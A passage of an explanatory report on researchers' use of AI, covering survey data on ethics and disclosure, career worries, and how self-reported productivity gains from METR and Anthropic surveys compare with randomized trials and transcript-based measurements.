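Of the 50 survey respondents, 30 had encountered ethical challenges, 10 had not and 10 were unsure. The most common challenges were data privacy (19 people) and authorship, including whether to disclose model use (16). Privacy matters especially in this field because researchers collect interviews and other personal data, and some worried about what would happen to a transcript once they pasted it into ChatGPT.

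Interviewees often disclosed little about their use of language models. Most saw no need to tell the ethics boards that approve studies on people. Some told participants only that a system used "AI", to avoid confusing them or changing their behavior. They compared using language models to write papers with using grammar checkers, which authors don't normally report. One thought readers should judge the finished text regardless of how the author had produced it. Some also feared that disclosure would make others doubt their work.

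This helps explain why computer scientists can say they are comfortable disclosing AI use, as they did to Liao and colleagues, and still leave it out of their papers. They may simply consider it irrelevant. The comparison to a grammar checker is fair for spelling but weaker for analysis, where a different tool could have led to different findings, and some of these researchers also used models for analysis.

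Interviewees who did not act on concerns they recognized cited deadlines and pressure to publish, and said they had little control over models that companies ran. Some took precautions, such as discussing each use with their team or keeping models away from interview data. Kapania and colleagues recruited partly through personal contacts, so their sample may favor people willing to discuss ethics, and other researchers could be less careful.

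#### Objections that better models would not remove

Liao and colleagues tried to separate ethical objections from worries about errors. They asked respondents to imagine models that never invented facts and always credited copyrighted text, and to rate how acceptable each use would be from 1 to 5. Developing ideas (2.9) and cleaning and analyzing data (3.0) still fell slightly on the unacceptable side, while the other four tasks averaged at least 3.4. Many respondents apparently thought researchers should develop ideas and clean and analyze data themselves.

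In *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work*, Angelini and Lyrvall (2026) analyzed answers from 3,785 doctoral students in science, engineering and health fields. They also found that comfort with AI varied by research task, and that few groups of students were simply for or against it.

In Liao and colleagues' survey, women, non-binary researchers and those of other genders found AI use less acceptable than men did (3.24 versus 3.60). Researchers with at least 11 years of experience had more ethical concerns about editing and data analysis than those with four to ten years. Computer scientists generally had fewer concerns than other researchers, perhaps because many of them study language models.

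Some objections concerned the companies behind the models. Of the 386 people who explained whether the provider mattered to them, 59% preferred open-source or non-profit models and 3% preferred commercial ones. Respondents often distrusted companies' motives or wanted to know how a model worked. A company can also change or withdraw a model, which makes it hard for others to repeat a study that used it.

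### Career prospects

Many of Anthropic's interviewees were unsure what their jobs would look like in a few years. One felt they came to work every day to put themselves out of a job. Some planned to specialize so they could review AI's work, and others expected to spend more time reaching agreement with colleagues while AI did the implementation. They already had jobs at a leading AI company, so a doctoral student looking for a first job might be more worried.

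*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey of AI researchers' attitudes, with 4,260 usable responses collected in June and July 2024 from researchers who had published AI-related papers. When asked for their biggest worry about AI, 7.1% named its impact on jobs and 4.0% its performance, including false answers. The question concerned AI's effects in general, not respondents' own careers. Because it asked for only one worry, many more than 7.1% may have been concerned about jobs.

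Newer surveys of AI researchers focus on the dangers of AI progress. In one, reported by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of respondents favored slowing or stopping frontier development. *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers careers, but it is based on interviews with students, not working researchers. In mathematics, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, informally surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs, of whom 69.9% said they had become less likely over the previous couple of months to stay in academic mathematics.

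### Does worry predict lower use?

Liao and colleagues found that people who worried more about language models used them less, but perceived benefit was a better predictor of use. They correlated respondents' opinions of using a model for each task with how often they did so.

| Task | Benefit and use | Risk and use | Acceptability and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 0.51 | −0.30 | 0.26 |
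| Editing | 0.56 | −0.28 | 0.28 |
| Ideation and framing | 0.65 | −0.37 | 0.39 |
| Direct writing | 0.58 | −0.40 | 0.41 |
| Data cleaning and analysis | 0.68 | −0.44 | 0.34 |
| Data generation | 0.67 | −0.45 | 0.38 |
| All tasks | 0.62 | −0.40 | 0.39 |

Some respondents saw little risk in using a model for a task but still didn't use one, probably because they saw little benefit. Use and benefit can't be compared exactly, since the team had 4,896 answers about use but only 2,738 about benefit. This is partly because respondents could skip a rating if they were unsure or had never used a model for that task. People who didn't use models at all may therefore be underrepresented in the benefit ratings.

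The correlations also do not show that opinions cause use, because using a model may shape a researcher's opinion of it. She may come to think it helps after using it. If she relies on it every day, she may also come to see it as less risky, whether through experience or to justify the habit.

Comparing groups also doesn't establish whether ethical concern reduces use. Women and non-binary researchers had greater ethical concerns, as did senior researchers, but neither group used models significantly less. For gender, this is weak evidence that concern has no effect. If concern reduced use as much as the correlation suggests, the gap in acceptability would lower use by only 0.1 to 0.2 points on the six-step scale, which the survey could easily have missed with about 130 respondents who were not men.

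Rules can also reduce use among people who aren't worried about the tools, as the ban on language models in peer review probably did. To learn whether worry itself changes behavior, one would have to survey the same researchers repeatedly and see whether their opinion of the models or their use of them changes first.

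## How much faster or more valuable researchers say their work has become

When METR surveyed technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent thought AI made their tasks three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. In March 2026, Anthropic's research staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Two outside analysts estimate that the true multiple was lower, one at roughly 1.55 and the other at roughly 2.5. Much of this disagreement arises because people use "productivity" for several quantities.

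### Speed gain and value gain

Suppose Ines, the invented doctoral student, works 40 hours in one week. She spends 36 of them on research that AI doesn't speed up. In the other 4, she has a coding agent build an interactive dashboard for her results, which would have taken her 120 hours by hand. Without AI, that week's tasks would have taken 156 hours (36 + 120), so her speed gain is 156/40, or 3.9.

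Ines would never have spent three weeks on a dashboard. She finds the dashboard about as useful as 8 hours of ordinary research. Her week was therefore worth 44 ordinary hours (36 + 8), a value gain of 44/40, or 1.1. METR gives a similar example, in which an academic uses AI to build a small website that adds little value but produces a speed gain of 3.9.

If Ines hadn't put a value on the dashboard, we could still infer limits on its value from her choices. It was presumably worth at least 4 hours, because she preferred it to 4 more hours of research, and less than 120, because she wouldn't have spent 120 hours building it by hand. A speed gain of 3.9 is therefore compatible with any value gain from 1.0 (no benefit) to almost 3.9.

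In a note on measuring productivity, METR (2026) explains that the same limits apply more generally. A person's *old tasks* are those they would do without AI, and their *new tasks* are those they choose once they have it. The value gain should be at least as large as the speed gain on old tasks and no larger than the speed gain on new tasks. A similar result holds for prices. If strawberries become very cheap and a family starts buying ten boxes a week instead of one, its weekly gain is less than the old price of ten boxes, because it would never have paid that much.

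METR illustrates this with a software engineer who divides an eight-hour day equally between documents and code changes, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change, and the engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work. The original four documents and four code changes now take six hours instead of eight, a speed gain of 1.33. The new output of four documents and eight code changes would have taken twelve hours without AI, a speed gain of 1.5. The value gain lies in between and depends on how useful extra code is without extra documents. METR assumes that value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, which gives a value gain of 1.41.

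In METR's second example, a code change used to take five hours and now takes one.

| Example | Speed gain on old tasks | Value gain | Speed gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, code changes twice as fast | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| Engineer, code changes five times as fast | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3 |
| Ines's week with the dashboard | 1 | 1.1 | 3.9 |

The range of speed gains widens as AI gets faster at some tasks but not others. These gains may therefore have become a worse guide to value as coding agents have improved.

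This ordering assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and choose their tasks to get the most value. But researchers may also use an agent because they enjoy it or want to learn how it works. If the dashboard turned out to be worth only 2 hours of research, Ines's value gain would be 38/40, or 0.95, and she would have done better without AI that week.

"Cadillac task" is METR's term for work that people take on only because AI has made it easy. Kwa gives examples from METR's staff, who have generated a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks and redone a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Such work can be useful, but valuing it by the hours it would have taken by hand greatly exaggerates how useful it is.

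### Faster staff or more staff

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, distinguishes two kinds of gain for a whole company. Serial labor acceleration means the same staff work faster. *Parallel labor acceleration* is how many times larger the company would have to be to match its output with AI if nobody had AI and the added people had similar skills and knowledge.

The parallel figure is usually larger for the same amount of help, because extra people can't share every task. Suppose AI cuts one of Ines's projects from 30 days to 20. To match that without AI, she would have to work 1.5 times as fast. Now suppose she has copies of herself instead. If one person has to do 12 days of the work in sequence and the copies can split the other 18 days evenly, finishing in 20 days would take 2.25 people (12 + 18/2.25), or more if they needed time to coordinate. A company could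 therefore describe the same benefit as a gain of 1.5 or 2.25.

### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

METR ran its survey from February to April 2026, mainly to separate value from speed. About 2% of the people it emailed responded, but its own staff and their contacts responded at a much higher rate. METR paid around 70% of participants an average of $200. The payments may have attracted some people without strong views on AI, but METR still thinks its sample could be badly skewed.

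Respondents had been programming for an average of 12 years. They had used AI for programming for 19 months and coding agents for seven. About half lived in the United States and a quarter in Europe. Half regularly used Claude Code. Researchers, academics and doctoral students made up 57% of the sample. The medians below cover engineers, founders and managers as well as AI researchers.

#### The questions and the answers

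METR asked one question about speed (how much longer people's tasks would take without AI) and three about value. It told respondents that value meant whatever they, their team or their leadership would find valuable.

For the first value question, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. For the second, METR had them imagine that their team had to replace them with people who had the same skills and knowledge but no AI, and asked "how many copies of you would it need to hire?" For the third, respondents gave a fraction of value, so an answer of one half corresponds to a value gain of 2.

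The median speed gain was 3x, and the medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x. METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3x in March 2025, reported 2x for March 2026 and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. These medians imply that growth would slow from about 54% in the first year to 25% in the second.

METR had predicted that speed gains would exceed value gains, and was surprised that the difference wasn't larger. Respondents may take on fewer Cadillac tasks than METR expected. They may also have found value hard to judge and answered all four questions based on speed, in which case the value figures are too high.

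#### Do the answers agree with each other?

METR could use the three value questions to check whether people answered consistently. Someone who would need two months without AI to match last month's work should also say that they would have produced about half the value without it. But METR found a meaningful discrepancy between these two answers. It also found no clear sign that the number of copies was higher than the number of months, which it had expected for the same reason that parallel labor acceleration tends to exceed serial.

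Answers to the value questions were moderately correlated, which suggests that respondents had a rough sense of whether AI helped them a little or a lot. The amounts could still be wrong, because a person who overestimates the benefit on one question will probably do so on the others. Respondents may also have guessed that METR would compare their answers and adjusted them to match.

METR gave each respondent points for suspicious answers, such as reporting more experience with agents than with language models in general, or saying on one question that AI helped and on another that it harmed. It removed the ten people with more than five points, leaving a sample of 349. Only about a third of respondents had no points. The most common problem was reporting shares of working time for different activities that added up to at least 150%.

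Most of METR's main results don't depend on how strict this filter is. The median speed gain is an exception because it lies close to a boundary between answers, so removing a few people could change it. This is another reason to treat the threefold gain as approximate.

#### Who reported larger gains

Respondents tended to report larger value gains if they used AI more, had more experience with it, worked at startups, or used the coding agents Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. These tools may have made them more productive, but people who benefit more also have more reason to use them, and enthusiasts may both use AI more and overrate it.

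METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group it examined. METR leans weakly towards thinking they were more accurate, because they knew of its 2025 trial, in which software developers overestimated how much AI had helped them. But they may have given that trial too much weight, or their work may suit AI less well. Response rates could also explain the difference. If enthusiasts are more likely to answer a survey, a group in which most people answer will report smaller gains than one in which 2% do, even if both benefit equally.

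#### Seven very large answers

METR looked closely at the seven people who reported a value gain of at least 10 on two or more questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Another two described what agents could do in ways that did not fit METR's own impression of the tools. One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected this had increased the quantity of output more than its value. METR had too little information to assess the last two.

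Removing these seven people from the sample of 349 would barely change the main results, which are medians, but their answers are useful evidence of how people estimate. In the two cases where METR could check a large estimate against finished work, the estimate was too high. METR did not examine the more typical answers in the same detail, and they might also be too high, by smaller amounts.

#### What people would give up to keep AI

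METR also asked what respondents would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was equivalent to 29% of their salary. If a person's pay matched the value of their work, and losing AI would reduce that value by 29%, their value gain from AI would be 1/0.71, or about 1.4 times. This equals the lowest of the three value medians.

The match could easily be a coincidence. METR did not know people's salaries, so it had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate them from each person's employer and location. Answers also varied widely, and some people offered more than their estimated wage. The larger problem is that an employer receives most of the benefit when an employee produces more. A researcher on a fixed salary might pay little for a tool that doubles the value of her work, or a lot for one that just makes her day more pleasant.

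METR suggests testing such answers by taking AI away from some participants for a month. It also recommends asking managers, or people who study productivity inside a company, to estimate the gain among employees. Both groups may be better able to compare many people's output and less likely to judge by how fast the work felt. METR considers the high averages in its own results plausible but suspects that people would give lower estimates if they thought for longer.

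### What Anthropic's staff reported

Anthropic's figures are harder to interpret because the company has published less about its questions and has switched between percentages and multiples. A 50% gain means 1.5 times as much output, and a 100% gain means twice as much.

#### From August 2025 to February 2026

Anthropic's August 2025 survey of 132 engineers and researchers found a self-reported productivity gain of 50%. This figure comes from a research post about how AI was changing work at the company, when Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were its most capable models. The later figures come from the system cards for new models.

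For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 system card in November 2025, a small group of heavy users reported a median gain of 100% and a mean above 200%. For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card in February 2026, 16 technical staff estimated gains ranging from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%.

With only 16 people, one answer can greatly affect the mean. If one person gave the 700% estimate, the other fifteen averaged about 115%. The median is less sensitive to extreme answers, but it could still have been noticeably different with another 16 people.

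The mean was lower than for Opus 4.5, probably because this sample was not limited to heavy users. No respondent thought the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than the one from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5.

#### The fourfold figure for Mythos Preview

The most widely discussed figure comes from the Claude Mythos Preview system card, published in April 2026. Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive they were with the model than without any AI. The company reported a wide range of answers and a geometric mean "on the order of 4×", which it said was consistent with its own experience of the model.

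*When AI builds itself*, a later essay by Anthropic, describes the same poll in more detail. Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much output with AI as without it. The geometric mean is also near four, so a few very large answers probably don't explain the result. Of Anthropic's figures, this one is the most clearly about researchers, though research teams can include engineers.

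The same system card gives a reason to doubt staff's first impressions of the model. During the first weeks of internal use, some employees claimed that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. When Anthropic investigated, it found real contributions that were smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic followed up mainly on positive claims, so it may have missed contributions that people underrated.

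Staff were also much more cautious about what the model could do alone. In a separate survey for the system card, only one of 18 participants thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. As with Opus 4.6, people who direct the model themselves could still see large gains.

### Greenblatt's objection

Greenblatt objected that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what the fourfold figure meant. The system card omitted the question, how long people spent on it and what Anthropic meant by productivity. METR says the poll was conducted on Slack, a workplace messaging service, where people may answer polls quickly.

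One natural reading is a serial labor acceleration of 4, meaning that Anthropic would do equally well without any AI assistance if every employee could do four hours' work, including meetings, thinking and writing, in one hour. Greenblatt considered this acceleration very unlikely. He estimated about 1.55 for all work and 1.75 for research engineering, and believed well-informed Anthropic employees would put the overall figure nearer to 1.5 than to 4. He stressed that he had little confidence in his estimate, which rests largely on judgment.

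Greenblatt's median forecast was that AI would fully automate coding in about four years. He would shorten this to about 1.3 years if he came to believe that Anthropic's serial labor acceleration was really 4, mainly because that would mean current models were already much more capable than he had thought.

Another statement in the system card made it harder to believe that Anthropic's fourfold figure measured serial labor acceleration. Anthropic estimated that AI would have to raise staff productivity by roughly ten times as much as it did at the time for the company's overall progress to double, whereas Greenblatt thought a serial labor acceleration of about 5 would be enough. The figure may have measured something else, or Anthropic may have had a very different model of research in mind.

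#### How a researcher could honestly answer four

A respondent could report a fourfold gain even if the serial figure were close to Greenblatt's. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff answered such questions by imagining how long their new tasks would have taken without AI. This method can give a nearly fourfold speed gain when the value of the work has hardly changed, as with Ines's dashboard.

Another possibility is that people thought mainly of coding. Someone who used to spend half the week on code and now writes it four times as fast works only 1.6 times as fast overall. A person answering a quick poll may recall a script that took an hour instead of an afternoon but overlook meetings, which took no less time than before.

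#### Anthropic's clarification

Anthropic has since answered part of the objection. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 gives more detail about the poll's method, and *When AI builds itself* explains that respondents compared their output with what they would have produced without any AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. This wording should exclude many Cadillac tasks, such as a website that a researcher would never have considered building.

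But people can do unnecessary work within a necessary project. Ines would have studied the order of arithmetic problems even without AI, and the dashboard belongs to that project. METR raises a similar problem with an estimate of AI's effect on the wider economy, which applies the measured time savings from individual Claude requests to whole categories of work. If people choose the requests within a category that suit AI best, large savings on those requests could still mean a small gain for the category. The word "output" is also ambiguous, because a researcher could take it to mean the number of finished experiments and charts or their value.

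Anthropic now expects that the true gain in March was "somewhat lower" than four. It notes that many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases or the exact definition, and that METR has found such estimates can be too high. It still considers the overall claim plausible and believes that a significant share of its technical staff do their core work several times faster with AI. The clarification makes the serial reading less likely, since the poll concerned individual output rather than what the whole company would accept in exchange for its AI.

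Greenblatt had also wanted Anthropic to state its own view of the gain, or let an outside group survey its employees, managers and leaders. He would rather hear from people who have thought about the different definitions of the gain than from a representative sample. Such people would be less likely to confuse speed with value, but they may have strong opinions about how fast AI is advancing.

#### An estimate from the amount of code

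Kwa, who works at METR but was giving his own opinion, considered the question without a survey. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that the contributors had previously spent half their time on code and that AI had not helped with anything else.

Kwa used a standard economic formula in which the value of research is the square root of the quantity of code, times the square root of the quantity of other work. With other work unchanged, eight times as much code then gives about 2.8 times as much research value (the square root of 8).

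Kwa's estimate depends little on how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work, staying between about 2.75 and 2.9 for a wide range of assumptions. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time on it once it becomes quick to write. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding far more than eight times as fast, which would leave them plenty of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend more time on it, and a smaller speed gain is enough to explain the same output. The estimate changes little because these two effects nearly cancel out.

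Other adjustments change the estimate more. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, which lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines than a person would for the same function. If it writes 1.83 times as many, a rough estimate from METR's early-2025 trial, the gain falls to about 2. A speed gain of 1.3 outside coding would raise the original 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

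The share of time spent on code is the weakest part of this calculation, because Kwa based it on what people he asked found reasonable. The formula gives a gain of 1.9 if the share is 30% and 4.3 if it is 70%. Eight times as much code is therefore consistent with either a gain not far above Greenblatt's figure or the gain staff reported. Better records of how Anthropic's researchers divided their time before AI could narrow this range considerably.

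### Why the figures don't form a trend line

The staff surveys between August 2025 and March 2026 do not fit a line drawn from the August figure of 1.5 to the March figure of 4. Such a line would imply that the gain doubles about every five months.

| Survey | Who answered | What they compared | Gain as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | Their productivity, in general terms | About 1.5 |
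| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Fewer than 20 heavy users | Productivity gain from the model | Median 2, mean above 3 |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 technical staff, not only heavy users | Productivity gain from the model | Median 2, mean about 2.5 |
| Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130 people across research teams | Output with the model and with no AI | Median about 4 |

The mean answer fell between the second and third surveys, even though the models had improved, because Anthropic had changed whom it asked. The median then doubled within a couple of months. Much of that increase may be due to Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, but Anthropic had also switched from surveying 16 people in several kinds of role to polling research teams. Nobody can separate the two effects without the individual answers.

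The size of the increase also depends on the kind of average. Comparing the mean of 2.5 for Opus 4.6 with the 4 for Mythos Preview gives an increase of 60%, while comparing medians gives 100%. The published summaries don't show whether anyone took part more than once.

Staff probably gained more from AI in spring 2026 than in summer 2025, since they had better models and, according to the company's records, were producing far more code. But the surveys can't show how much more they gained.

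METR's figures of 1.3, 2 and 2.5 are easier to compare because the same people answered the same question about all three years. But only the 2 describes the time when they answered, while the 1.3 is from memory and the 2.5 is a prediction. People who feel much faster now may remember the past as slower than it was. The 1.3 for 2025 is at least close to what developers in METR's trial that spring believed, which was that AI had made them about 1.3 times as fast. METR hopes to survey the same participants again, which would show whether their estimate for March 2027 is close to the 2.5 they predicted.

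## Do researchers' estimates match measured work?

In a randomized trial in early 2025, software developers believed that AI had cut the time their tasks took by 20%, but it had increased that time by 19%. METR (2026) knew of no other study that had compared people's estimates with timed measurements of the same quantity for the same people. METR's later experiments suggest that newer tools do save time, but those experiments can't show how accurate today's survey answers are.

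### What an error in "twice as fast" would look like

Suppose Ines, the invented doctoral student, says that AI makes her twice as fast. Last month's tasks took her 100 hours, so her claim implies they would have taken 200 without AI. She can check the 100 hours against her calendar, but she can't check the 200 because she never did those tasks without AI. She has overestimated her speed gain if they would have taken 130 hours, a gain of 1.3, and underestimated it if they would have taken 260, a gain of 2.6.

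A randomized trial doesn't have to rely on researchers' estimates of how long their work would have taken without AI. It randomly assigns some tasks to be done without AI, and the time those tasks take shows roughly how long the others would have taken without it.

### The early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 experienced developers who contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it contained 1.1 million lines of code.

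Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The team then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI for each task, except for 25 early tasks that it assigned differently. Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

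Listing the tasks before the coin flip kept AI from influencing which tasks counted. If an agent made it easy to build an unnecessary dashboard, for example, the developer couldn't add it to the total.

The team also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result.

| Estimate | Change in task time with AI | Equivalent speed gain |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 39% less | 1.64 |
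| Machine learning experts' prediction | 38% less | 1.61 |
| Developers' prediction | 24% less | 1.32 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less | 1.25 |
| Measured result | 19% more | 0.84 |

The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data, ran from 2% to 39% more time. The slowdown may therefore have been small, but even a 2% slowdown would be far from the 20% time saving developers believed in.

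Developers reported the task times themselves, and the team checked some of them against screen recordings. These reports are still more reliable than the estimates of AI's effect, because it is easier to say how long a task took than how long it would have taken under other conditions. Although developers misjudged the difference AI made, they were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest. The correlation between predicted and actual time was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it.

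The recordings suggest why work with AI might have felt faster than it was. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the output and doing nothing visible on screen. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time seem shorter.

#### How large a correction would this imply?

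The developers' error can be measured as a ratio or as a difference, and each gives a different correction to Ines's "twice as fast". They thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but the true figure was 0.84, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing Ines's answer by the same factor gives 1.3 times as fast. Measured as a difference, they overestimated the saving by 39 percentage points of task time. Ines thinks AI halves her task time. If she overestimates the saving by 39 points too, AI saves her only 11% and makes her 1.1 times as fast.

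The two corrections differ more for larger answers. The median speed gain of 3 in METR's 2026 survey would become 2.0 by the first method and 1.4 by the second. One trial with one average effect can't show which method is better, or whether people who gain a lot from AI misjudge their gains, so neither corrected figure should be treated as an estimate of respondents' actual gains.

#### What carries over to researchers today

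The slowdown is weak evidence of how current AI affects developers' speed. The developers used the AI tools available from February to June 2025, before coding agents became common in their work. They also had an advantage over the AI because they knew their projects very well, and the models lacked much of that unwritten knowledge. Becker and colleagues think their results are consistent with large speed gains on small, new projects, which would include most of Ines's scripts.

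One participant, writing in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, thought it would be a mistake to cite the result three months later. A reader replied that he seemed to be looking for reasons to dismiss a study that had shown his memory to be wrong. He answered that he objected to misinterpretations of the study, not to its results. He was probably right that the measured slowdown would soon be out of date, but better tools don't necessarily make people better at estimating what they would get done in a month without them.

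Experience with AI might help people judge their speed more accurately. Kwa attributes the developers' misjudgment partly to inexperience with AI, which wouldn't apply to Anthropic's staff. In the trial, developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the others, and speed didn't clearly improve over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. But those results only cover how fast developers worked, so they don't show whether more experienced users judge their speed better.

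The forum post *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* reanalyzes the trial and concludes that the data were compatible with both large speedups and large slowdowns, even without any progress in AI. If so, the average slowdown is less certain than the confidence interval suggests, and some people who report large gains could be right about their own work, though the 16 developers were still wrong on average.

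### Why the follow-up became unreliable

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. Tasks took the original developers 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more) (METR, 2026). Both intervals include no effect. METR considers the results very weak evidence about the size of any speed gain and is redesigning the experiment.

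A growing number of developers refused to do half of their tasks without AI. They were the people who expected AI to help them most, so their absence probably lowered the measured gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing. One developer from the first trial wanted to help update the result but did not want to give up AI.

Developers who did take part could withhold tasks, and 30% to 50% of them told METR they had done so. This also lowers the measured speedup, potentially by a lot. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take four hours each by hand and three with AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and two with AI. For all ten tasks, AI cuts the total from 72 hours to 28, a 2.6-fold speedup. If the developer withholds the two long tasks to avoid doing them by hand, the totals are 32 and 24 hours, and the speedup falls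 to 1.3-fold. One participant described avoiding tasks like the two long ones.

Some developers also left unfinished tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. If developers mostly abandoned the slowest tasks, work without AI would look faster than it was, which would again lower the measured gain from AI.

Timing was unreliable when developers ran several agents at once. A developer might start an agent on one task, work on another while waiting, and then not know how many minutes to record for each. Counting the waiting time would make AI look slower, and forgetting the time spent switching back and checking would make it look faster. The trial also timed each task separately, so it could miss the benefit of doing several at once. On balance, the measured gain is probably too low for people who work this way.

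METR thinks its estimates are likely a lower bound on AI's effect on these developers. It adds that the people and tasks missing from its data seem to be a minority, which limits the error, although those people include the heaviest users of AI.

The forum post *cyborg evals* describes a problem that could instead raise the measured gain. Engineers who have come to depend on AI may now be slower without it than they used to be. In the post's example, a task that took people 8 hours in 2024 now takes 20 hours without AI. If it takes 5 hours with AI, the speedup is 4x by today's baseline and 1.6x by the 2024 baseline. Today's baseline is right for predicting what would happen if AI tools disappeared tomorrow, but the 2024 baseline is better for estimating how much more people produce than they would have if the tools had never existed, which is closer to what forecasters want to know.

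### Estimating unaided time from transcripts

METR's next method used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026, so nobody had to work without AI. For each person and day, METR estimated how long the work would have taken without AI and divided that by the time the person spent on it.

METR measured time spent by counting the ten-minute windows in which a person typed a message. Messages at 10:02, 10:07 and 10:31 would count as 20 minutes of work. Each window counts only once, however many agents the person is running, so this method measures parallel work better than the trial did. But it leaves out windows spent reading code without typing, so it overestimates how fast people work.

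A language model, OpenAI's GPT-5, estimated from shortened transcripts how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the work unaided. METR told it to ignore failed and abandoned tasks, time spent setting up agents, and bugs that an agent had introduced and then fixed. If GPT-5 estimated that the code Ines spent 20 minutes on would have taken two hours by hand, her *time savings factor* would be 6.

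The seven people's factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. METR calls these figures a soft upper bound, meaning that the true productivity gain is probably lower, for several reasons:

- People use AI for work they would otherwise skip. METR examined eight code submissions from one person, and work that would not have happened without AI made up about 47% of the estimated unaided time.
- The transcripts leave out the rest of the day, including meetings and other work that AI may not speed up.
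- Staff usually work on things they know well, so they would need less time than the typical experienced engineer whom GPT-5 had in mind.

METR compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 estimates by METR staff. They usually agreed to within a factor of two or three, and GPT-5's were mostly higher. This is a limited test because the staff were also guessing how long the work would have taken, so the agreement doesn't show that either set of estimates is accurate.

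METR also asked several of the staff, on a few working days, how many times faster Claude Code had made that day's tasks. All of their answers were below the model's central estimate, whereas people in the 2025 trial had claimed more than the measurement showed. The model's figure was probably too high, so the lower answers don't mean that METR's staff underestimated their gains. A survey can therefore look too optimistic or too cautious depending on what it is compared with.

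The person with the highest factor also ran the most agents in parallel, averaging at least 2.3 main agents at once, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the others. Running more agents may really increase output, or the person may just be completing more tasks of lower value, and transcripts alone don't show which is true.

### Comparing two models on the same task

METR's November 2026 pilot returned to random assignment, but all participants used AI, either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. They had to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that further trains an existing model. METR found that people using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast (8/4.4).

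This design avoids the main problems of the follow-up trial. Nobody had to give up AI, so enthusiasts had less reason to refuse to take part. METR chose the task, so participants couldn't withhold tasks. The task is also real AI research engineering, whereas the earlier trials used general software projects.

The 1.8 figure compares one model with another, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast on this task, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 made them three times as fast, the figure for Fable 5 would be 5.4. The pilot therefore can't confirm or refute the fourfold gain over working without AI that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview.

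A single task also can't represent a researcher's month. The script's running time is easy to measure, so an agent can try a change and see at once whether it worked. Ines couldn't find out as quickly whether her question was worth asking. The ratio could even change within the same task, because people tend to find the easy improvements first, and a newer model might help more with the hard ones.

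To compare working with current models to working without AI, the forum post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes giving people the latest coding agent and timing them on tasks that have an estimated completion time from before AI assistance. Its example is a basic JavaScript interpreter, estimated to take an engineer 80 hours in 2022. Testing a new model on 50 tasks that take an hour each with AI would cost around $10,000, or perhaps ten times that for specialists such as AI researchers. This would avoid the problem of engineers refusing to work without AI or being out of practice at it. But some of the older times would be estimates, and any error in them would directly affect the result.

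### What would calibrate a survey

To measure how far off survey answers are, researchers would have to collect both estimates and timings of the same quantity from the same people. Comparing surveys with separate experiments isn't enough. METR notes that surveys have tended to show larger gains than experiments, but most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys in 2025 or later, so the larger gains may be partly due to better tools.

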